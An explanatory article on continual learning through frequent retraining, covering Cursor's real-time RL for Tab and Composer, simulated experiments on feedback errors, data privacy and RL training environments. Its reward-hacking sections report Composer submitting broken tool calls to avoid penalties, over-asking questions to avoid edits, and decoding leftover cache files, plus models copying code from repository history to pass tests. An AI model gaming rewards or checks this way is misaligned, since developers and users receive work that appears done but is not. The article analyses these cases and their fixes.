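# Frequent small retraining as a route to continual learning in AI systems

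## How language models are trained, frozen and replaced

Frequent small retraining is a way of keeping an AI model current. The developer updates one shared model in short training runs, hours to weeks apart, and releases a new version after each run. Continual learning, an older and broader idea, means lasting improvement from new experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. People learn this way, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly do not. Developers train a model, stop training, test it, and serve it unchanged until its successor is ready. A developer might get continual learning, or something close to it, by running this cycle much faster.

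### Weights, checkpoints and training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The network reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities by some measure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and for most purposes it is the model. Developers can copy it, test it, release it, or go back to it when a later one turns out worse.

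The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns from billions or trillions of examples by predicting the next token of each text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but does not consistently answer questions. Post-training then refines the base model for use. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

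In RL, the model is called the policy when it is seen as a rule for choosing what to do next. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and its score is the reward. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model attempts the same task several times. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, a grader runs the program's tests, and two of eight attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each passing rollout is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The update makes the choices in the passing rollouts more probable and those in the failing rollouts less probable. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

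Developers often add a leash. As Wolfe explains in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, training can maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint:

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ reference)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). If the old model gave "yes" and "no" equal chances and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of new from old is about 0.37. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, and the divergence of old from new is about 0.51.

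### Freezing, testing and release

Before release, a developer alternates between post-training and testing until the results meet its specification. It then stops adjusting the weights, evaluates the finished checkpoint, combines it with filters, tools and an interface, and deploys the whole system. After that, nothing a user types changes the weights. Even praising the model in a chat has no effect on them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. Transformer considers this a protection, since hostile users could otherwise train the model to be racist. Freezing the weights also means that the test results apply to the deployed model. Chan notes in the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) that a developer's published safety results describe one static model. Those results may not hold for a model that has changed since.

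A developer doesn't always have to repeat all of this for the next version. According to Transformer, developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, which may be true of some releases but is wrong as a general rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists continual fine-tuning among the ordinary forms of maintenance after release, as a way to keep a large model up to date without repeating pretraining. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Updates every few hours would be impossible if developers couldn't keep the results of pretraining, the most expensive stage, and change only the later ones.

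### What a frozen model can still pick up

A frozen model can still adapt to the text in its input. If the input contains three invoices with their accounting codes, a capable model will usually code a fourth in the same way. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The amount of text a model can take in at once, its context window, has since reached one to two million tokens in several models, according to Transformer. But the model loses what it learned when the text is removed. The next session starts from the same weights, so the system has to learn the same things again.

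Developers work around this with notes. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a model that works through tasks with tools such as a file editor. Each session starts with a fresh context, into which the program loads instructions written by the user and notes the model wrote as it worked, such as build commands or details of a bug it tracked down. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes are loaded. The model may not follow either file, and Anthropic warns that long instruction files reduce adherence. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a later addition called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences and rewrites the stored notes, either automatically or after a person has reviewed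 the changes.

Notes have an advantage in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets from a given amount of experience. One remark from a user, once in the file, can alter every later session, whereas the eight rollouts in the bug example gave the training only eight pass-or-fail results.

Changing the weights can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A model might score 80% on finance questions, then 55% after training on biology alone. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a standard measure of forgetting called backward transfer. It is the model's final accuracy on each earlier task minus its accuracy just after learning that task, averaged across the earlier tasks. In this example, backward transfer is −25 points.

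A system that stores what it learns as written instructions can also forget. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was taken through three unrelated tasks in turn: tool use, financial questions and biology. One method, GEPA, left the weights alone and repeatedly rewrote the model's standing instructions. It gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Another method trained the weights while pulling the model toward its own previous version, and it finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. The experiment used one small model and one order of tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over, but it is evidence against the assumption that whatever a system keeps as text is safe from later learning.

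### Three things under one name

For decades continual learning meant, in practice, avoiding catastrophic forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* proposes a wider meaning, growing competence as the world changes, and writes every method in one form:

θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

An update rule U takes the learner's state θ and a new batch of experience D and produces a new state. The rule may alter weights, edit a prompt, write to a memory or do nothing. This formula is general enough to cover three quite different practices that people all call continual learning.

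Continual learning can mean carrying notes forward as text. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory and so has a commercial interest in this approach, argues in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) that agents should learn from experience mainly through updates to their context. The term can also mean periodically retraining one shared model, which gives every user the same new weights regardless of whose experience went into them. It also covers weight changes that belong to a single user, firm or running copy. Chan describes two scenarios of this kind. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute on the company's business. In the other, half the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

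A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is an inexpensive way to give one firm its own weights. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, the addition is the product of two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A provider can keep one copy of the large model and a separate adapter for each customer.

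Some of the disagreement over whether retraining counts as continual learning comes from confusing these practices. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom imagines a company that collects records of its coding agent's successful work and uses them to train a new model every month. Nathom grants that the result might be a very strong coder but argues that it could not fully take over a job, because such training improves the model's general picture of the world without teaching it the current state of the work at hand. This is a good argument against replacing individual memory with shared retraining. It is weaker against shared retraining combined with a notes file, since the file can hold at least some of that state.

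### A definition and four cases

Subramani and Arike use a deliberately loose test in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts written with colleagues on the forum LessWrong. They count an agent as a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", whether to the weights, the context, a memory bank, the tools or the program around the model. Whether an agent passes this test is close to a yes-or-no question, but how good a continual learner it is depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and skill, and how well it avoids catastrophic forgetting.

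Continual learning is a matter of degree on several scales. Updates can be rare or frequent, and each can draw on a whole dataset or a single example; Wolfe describes a range from batch training to streaming. Memories can be shared among all copies of a model or belong to one. Either people or the agent can choose what the agent learns. The agent can do this by seeking out useful experience under a fixed update rule, or even by designing its own training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series, adds two scales that matter for safety: whether a person can read the update, and how far updates can move the agent from the checkpoint that the developer tested.

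Four cases, three of them from existing products, show where the definition holds and where it wobbles.

| Case | What changes | How often | Experience per update | Whose update | Who chooses the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Weights | About every two months | A large training run | All users | The developer |
| Rapid checkpoints | Weights | Every five hours | Billions of tokens of use | All users | The developer, from users' reactions |
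| Notes file | Text | Whenever the model saves a note | As little as one correction | One project | Mostly the model |
| Company adapter | Added weights | Once, or on a schedule | The company's examples | One company | The company or its supplier |

The top two rows are both from Cursor, which released Composer 2 in March 2026 and announced Composer 2.5 on May 18. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, between such releases, the company can also ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, trained on users' reactions to the current one. Whether either case counts as an update "during deployment" depends on what we call the agent. If the agent is a single checkpoint, neither counts, because each checkpoint stays frozen while it serves users, and this would be true even if Cursor shipped a new one every minute. Both count if the agent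 is the service that users know as Composer, but by that definition so does replacing a model once a year.

It seems more sensible to read "agent" as the service, because people use the service and it changes while they use it. A yes-or-no answer then distinguishes very little, so the scales are needed to separate the two cases, which differ in more than speed. Cursor credits Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods, and the new version started from the same Kimi checkpoint as its predecessor. The five-hour cycle learns from use and adjusts the weights already in service, so its changes can accumulate. It is frequent but not sample-efficient, because each step uses billions of tokens.

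The notes file easily passes the test. The agent updates it while working, the update carries over to the next session, and the model itself selects what to save. Transformer would not call this learning, since it reserves the word for changes to weights. It likens a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Much of that disagreement is about the definition of "learning". The practical difference between notes and weight changes is that a user can read the notes and delete them, which restores the model exactly as it was tested.

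Whether an adapter meets the definition depends on how often it is retrained. If a supplier trains it once on a firm's documents and hands it over, the firm has a customised frozen model. Chan lists adapters among the incomplete solutions because they are usually trained once and do not build on one another. If the supplier retrains the adapter every night on the day's work, it meets the definition and is perhaps the closest of the four cases to an employee who learns a particular workplace. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to individual organisations, but they do not say whether this would involve adapters.

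Shortening the interval between versions from two months to five hours makes a model's knowledge more current, but leaves less time to test each release. It does not by itself reduce the amount of experience a model needs to learn something, or let the model learn something for one user alone. It is also unclear whether a hundred small updates overwrite more or less of what a model has learned than one large update does.

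## A production model retrained every few hours

Before Cursor retrained Composer every few hours, it did the same with Cursor Tab, the autocomplete in its code editor. The company has described both cycles in detail. It serves a checkpoint, records how users react to the output, turns those reactions into rewards, updates the weights and releases the new version. Cursor reported the performance figures itself, and an outside group would need the company's logs to check them.

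### Teaching autocomplete when to stay silent

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If Tab is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so a good autocomplete has to show nothing when its suggestion is likely to be wrong. One way to do this is with a separate filter. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a simple statistical model to score suggestions based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to use the reward to train Tab itself to withhold suggestions that were likely to be wrong.

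Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above some threshold t. An accepted suggestion earns 1 − t, a rejected one earns −t, and silence earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

This is positive only when p is greater than t. In Jain's example t is 25%, so the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and is worth showing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model only has to learn whether p is above or below t, and never has to output p itself. Cursor's production reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

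To update the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which rests on this equation:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ]

J is the average reward, s is the situation (here, the state of the user's code), a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights. As in GRPO, the update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, in proportion to the reward.

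The equation holds only if the recorded actions come from the model being updated. Suppose the old model showed a kind of bad suggestion half the time and the new one shows it a tenth of the time. The old logs contain five times as many examples of it as the new model would produce, so a second update from those logs would penalize it as if it were still common. Fresh, on-policy data avoids this, but collecting it requires releasing the new model and recording what users do. Jain says it takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per step, although many will not lead to a suggestion and not every user allows training.

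The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. On the same work, the number of accepted suggestions would therefore stay about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected ones would fall. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would drop from 70 to about 49. Tab seems to have become much less annoying without becoming noticeably more helpful, which is roughly what the reward encouraged. The comparison is between two whole models, so it does not isolate the effect of the live updates.

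### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a harder case because it carries out whole tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, and the user may respond with a new instruction, a complaint or nothing. Developers mostly train such models in simulated workspaces. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the user is not. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Training on real use removes both problems.

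In each cycle, software in the editor records users' reactions to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and condenses them into reward signals, which it uses to adjust all of the model's weights, not just an adapter. Because an update can make the model worse in ways the reward does not measure, the new checkpoint must pass regression tests, including the company's own CursorBench, before it replaces the old one.

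All this takes about five hours, so the data stays fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy even then, and that they need large batches to see any progress. They expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, a version that writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts. The test gave different versions of the product to different groups of users and compared the results.

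| Measure | Change with real-time RL |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before the response | −10.3% |

These improvements are all modest. Cursor gives no sample sizes, error ranges or starting values, and does not say how many updates separate the two versions. The test compares one improved model with one baseline, so it cannot show whether the hundredth update adds as much as the first, and the 2.28% gain cannot be extrapolated to a year of five-hour updates. The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewards. If so, gains on them are better evidence that the optimisation worked than that the code improved.

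### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means raising the training score in a way the designers did not intend. Composer did this at least twice.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on some task. A valid attempt would then average −0.6, while a broken call would count as 0 because Cursor discarded the example. This accidentally gave Composer a way to avoid the penalty, similar to the option to stay silent that Cursor had intentionally given Tab. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

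Composer also learned to ask questions when it should have been working. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often the right response to ambiguous requests, and Cursor wanted some of them, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

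Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores the data. They also claim that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will complain, which helps developers find the flaw the model exploited.

Their own cases only partly support this claim. In the broken-call case, the pipeline deleted the examples in which users had most reason to be unhappy, so their complaints could not have affected the reward. In the other case, Cursor found the problem by monitoring edit rates. Persistence, one of the headline measures, might even have hidden the problem. If Cursor calculates it as a share of the edits Composer makes, a model that avoids risky edits will score better while doing less work.

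Staff can also monitor simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. Cursor's monitoring tools caught Composer finding and decoding a leftover cache file to recover part of the missing code in one task, and decompiling a program library in another.

Live use does add measurements that the designers of the reward did not write, such as whether people keep the code or come back angry. These should eventually expose a hack that leaves the user with nothing, but they may miss one that leaves the user satisfied with bad code. Jackson and colleagues argue that a better score must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition rules out the second kind of hack by assumption.

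### When small errors in judging accumulate

Cursor repaired its reward whenever it found a fault, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a model keeps learning from badly judged feedback. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this in simulation. The learners were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, small enough for a phone or laptop. Everything a model learned went into a low-rank adapter. The model attempted 30 tasks each day for a simulated user, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Training that night made the model imitate the accepted attempts. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated "lives", some a year long.

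Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. A regular exam scored the model from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks it never trained on, and the 0.6-billion-weight model started at about 13. The lives differed mainly in the judge.

| How the judge chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63 | 61 after a year (one life) |
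| The model's opinion of its own work | 27 | – |
| The model's opinion, with the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model reading the user's reaction | 23 | – |
| The same, accepting only clear verdicts | 45 | 15 after 60 days |
| No learning | 14 | – |

The year-long lives were separate from the 14-day ones. In the two rows with a separate reader, the users were more realistic and could be vague or polite about a failure.

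Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. Those that relied only on their own evaluations averaged 55 after a week, then lost half of that over the next week. The decline appeared in all four adapter designs Kongsilp tried, including some meant to protect earlier learning.

The separate reader was a small frozen model, so the learner could not influence how it scored, but it failed in a different way. Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57, near the best possible result. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night, when each trained on one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up. In one, a shopper looking for loafers got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt full marks.

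Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five lives stood at 53 to 60 on day 14, but they too fell, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, while the judge with access to the true outcome accepted about 20. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp did not test a perfect judge limited to two lessons a day, which would settle the question.

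Across 97 of the 14-day lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only produce failures. The first night is better evidence, since every life began at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one, which had never learned from anything, ended below 28.

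Even a perfect reader of reactions cannot infer from them what the user doesn't know. Kongsilp also ran the models on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the outcome is recorded in a database that the simulated customer never sees. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. In about 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted, the agent had similarly failed without the customer noticing. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%. When lessons were chosen by true outcome, it still fell to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model improved, while its scores on other kinds of task dropped. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only three lives per condition and no control without learning.

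The results in WebShop changed so sharply partly because there was little to learn. The untrained model usually ran out of steps before buying anything, and completed a purchase on 19% of the exam tasks. After two weeks of correct lessons it bought something on 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A few examples can teach or destroy a habit like pressing the buy button, but subtler skills may be slower to gain and lose. The judge that knew the true outcome also differed from the others in a second way, because the model could retry failed tasks and train on the comparison only under the other judges.

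At Cursor, one misread reaction among billions of tokens has almost no weight, so a single bad night should not ruin Composer. Random errors also tend to average out in a large batch, but consistent errors do not. If users routinely accept code with a hidden security flaw, the model learns the same wrong lesson from every batch, and larger batches only make it learn that lesson more reliably. Cursor's best protection is probably that it relies partly on what users do. Kongsilp suggests this as the next step, since politeness doesn't distort a purchase, a return or an edit. Deleting the code is a fairly clear sign that a programmer rejected it, even if they said thanks first.

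### Slow feedback and noisy signals

Learning after release makes most sense where a system can measure its results. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that such a system should never stop learning, because the world is too varied and changeable for any finite period of training to cover. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed an algorithm that assigned drivers to passengers and updated itself from the results. Lyft reported that the algorithm brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. The paper also presents Cursor Tab as a success, based on Cursor's figures.

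A completed ride is a clear result and an accepted suggestion is nearly as clear, but the result of a coding task that runs for half a day is much less so. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. If a task takes eight hours and a new checkpoint appears every five, the model that started the task is out of date before the user has judged its work. Cursor would then have to retrain less often or train on older data and accept the problems it has tried to avoid. Behdin and colleagues note that the need for fresh data comes from the policy gradient method rather than the task, so a different algorithm might depend on it less.

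A user who judges a finished piece of work does give a more meaningful verdict than one who reacts to a single edit, but that verdict is harder to learn from. A long attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it is hard to tell from one score at the end which step went wrong. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act the same way without them. This corrects the specific mistake more precisely, but something has to find the error and write the hint.

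Noise also limits who can run such a loop. Users delete good code because their plans change and keep bad code because they haven't noticed the fault. Averaging over many users removes much of this noise, but a developer with a thousand customers would need weeks to collect the data Cursor gets in five hours. By then the data would be stale unless the same checkpoint had stayed in service throughout.

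### Whose work the model learns from

Cursor can train only on data its users let it keep. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode, but it may store and train on everyone else's code, prompts and actions in the editor. Users make the choice when they create an account, and some allow training by accident. In a guide from the privacy company DeleteMe, the writer admits to having done so. The rival editor Zed trains on edit-prediction data only if users opt in.

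Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and an administrator can stop members from switching it off. The training data therefore probably comes more from individuals and small projects than from the large private codebases where companies do much of their work. Composer could get steadily better at what the users in its training data want while learning little about everybody else. This complicates Cursor's plan to tailor the model to particular organisations, since those organisations would have to turn Privacy Mode off.

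Fast retraining also gives users little time to change their minds about sharing their code. Code that a programmer writes in the morning can influence a checkpoint released that evening, and turning on Privacy Mode the next day cannot remove that influence from the weights.

Data from use can also make benchmark results less reliable. handyai reports in *Model Drop* that an old copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally got into the training data of another model, Grok 4.5, and gave it an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor uses the same benchmark to decide whether to release a new Composer checkpoint, so a similar leak into Composer's training data would weaken the check on every later update.

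### Newer loops

It is unclear whether Cursor still updates Composer every few hours. The announcement of Composer 2.5 in May 2026 does not mention real-time RL. The model was still in service in November, according to outages.live's *Cursor* (2026), which relays a notice of degraded service. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and that the two companies' product and model teams have merged. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

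The most prominent recent use of Cursor's data was in a slower training cycle, for Grok 4.5, a large named release that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training included trillions of tokens of real interactions between developers and agents. The announcement describes no live updates after release.

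The clearest production case elsewhere is at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the site's home page, with daily RL updates based on what people click. In a ten-day A/B test, the version with daily updates had a consistently higher click-through rate than the version without. The feedback is closer to Cursor Tab's than to Composer's, because a click arrives within seconds. The test is cleaner than Tab's in one respect, because it compares the same system with and without the updates. But clicks measure interest, and a suggested query can attract them without helping people find what they need.

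Other developers are trying to offer this retraining loop to companies without Cursor's traffic or engineers. UA.News' *Trajectory привлек $45 млн в раунде Series A* describes Trajectory, a start-up that lets a business connect an open model to its own applications, collect feedback on the results and retrain. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and where professionals can define what counts as good work. That could produce better judgments than the reactions of hurried users, but cost more per example.

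*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a written step between collecting data and training. The developer collects records of the model's attempts from the users' side, extracts lessons from them as text, trains those lessons into the weights on its own servers and redeploys the model for another round. Better attempts should then yield better lessons. The same feedback could also amplify mistakes, as it did in Kongsilp's self-judging models, if nothing outside the loop checks whether the lessons are true.

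## Reinforcement-learning environments as the source of new skills

When a model learns from live use, it gets one attempt at each task. A programmer asks Composer for a particular feature once, reacts to the result and moves on. This is enough when many people want similar things and the model often succeeds, but it works poorly for tasks the model rarely gets right, because users won't tolerate a thousand failed attempts. To teach those tasks, developers use reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt the same task as many times as the developers want.

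### What an environment contains

An environment gives the model a set of actions, such as running code or clicking a button, and a setting that responds to them. Each task adds a prompt that sets the goal and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and a copy of Excel, where it has to build a pivot table. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one, because a code repository is fairly easy to set up.

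All this usually runs in a sandbox, a sealed container that keeps the model's actions from affecting other systems. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a framework for building environments, gives the training program three commands: "reset" restores the starting state, "step" carries out one action and "state" returns the current status. Resetting lets a thousand attempts start from the same point, so differences in score come mainly from what the model did. The attempts can also run in parallel. In *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) discusses thousands of parallel rollouts and sandboxes on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that run the model.

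### From a missing feature to a reward

Suppose the programmers of an online shop once added discount codes. An environment builder takes the repository as it stood just before that change and asks the model to add the feature. The grader runs twelve tests. Nine check that the rest of the shop still works and pass from the start. The other three check the discount codes and fail until the feature exists. The reward is 1 if all twelve pass and 0 otherwise.

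The training program starts 64 copies of the sandbox. In each, the model reads files, edits code, runs the shop and submits its work. Four of the 64 attempts pass, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in those four.

But suppose two of those four passed because the model copied the feature from the later version, which was still in the repository's history. The tests pass either way, so training rewards copying as strongly as programming. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned this trick. The builder has to remove the history, run the task again and look for the next loophole. A supplier told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

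The task must also be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is only 15% in a group of eight attempts, compared with 73% in a group of 64 and 92% in a group of 128. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with harder ones.

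Training in a reinforcement-learning environment makes a model succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally, but it can't teach a skill the model shows no trace of. To teach harder tasks, developers mix tasks of different difficulty, so that training on the ones the model sometimes solves helps it start solving others. If a model never succeeds at anything close to the missing skill, the developer has to supply worked examples first or wait for a better base model.

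### Cost, supply and quality

Barber and Denain collected these prices, mostly from their interviews.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

On these figures, a good copy of Slack plus 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $600,000, and training on them would cost another $720,000. Training on a badly made task therefore wastes more money on computing than the task cost to buy.

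Total spending is harder to establish. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and forecasts that developers' spending will grow three to five times into 2026. If Anthropic's spending started at $50 million and grew at that rate, it would reach $150–250 million. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because the $1 billion was planned rather than spent, and Wing VC's estimate covers only some suppliers. Even $1 billion would be small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

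Demand has grown. Scale AI, a large data supplier, said that RL made up more than half of its training work in February, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Another supplier, Snorkel AI, increased its annualised revenue from roughly $20 million to over $350 million in a year (Reuters, *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). In July 2026 Mercor, best known for hiring experts to produce training data, bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Most of these companies also sell other data, so their revenue overstates the market for environments. Chinese developers reportedly spend $500 million a year with American suppliers, but this also overstates spending on environments, for which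 *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes there is no separate figure.

Good environments remain scarce despite all this money. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Sherwin Wu of OpenAI saw a shortage of start-ups able to keep up with the leading developers' needs. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI carelessly write copies of websites that are buggy and useless. Buyers may not discover the faults until they start training. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese developers buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those work. Reuters says that Snorkel now has AI systems do much of the checking, while human experts still devise the tasks and grading rules.

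### Why a checkable result may not be enough

Environments suit work whose results a program can check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many parallel attempts against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. The discount-code task meets both conditions.

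Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary applications and websites. He thinks progress has been much slower there than in coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and shut most AI agents out of Amazon's site. Developers therefore have to copy the applications. The newsletter SemiAnalysis describes this as rote engineering, slow enough that developers hand much of it to outside suppliers.

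Patel offers two other explanations. Models see far less high-quality image and video data than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about as much context as a million tokens of text. These explanations can be tested against replayability. A model that reads a page as structured text, in an application that nobody has copied for practice, should do well if images are the problem and struggle if the lack of replay is. Environments of both kinds exist, so developers could run the comparison, but Patel reports none and gives no figures for the slow progress.

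A high computer-use score in late 2026 would not settle the matter either, because Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build faithful copies of applications to practice on. In November, ChinaTalk attributed a model's sudden competence in Slack or Google Docs to this sort of training. This fits Patel's account, but it is a general remark rather than an experimental result. Success in unfamiliar applications without such practice would be evidence against his account.

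The prices also suggest that replay is a temporary obstacle for computer use. A thousand good copies at $300,000 each would cost $300 million, under 2% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. The shortage is more likely of people who can build and check the copies than of money, and better coding models should ease it.

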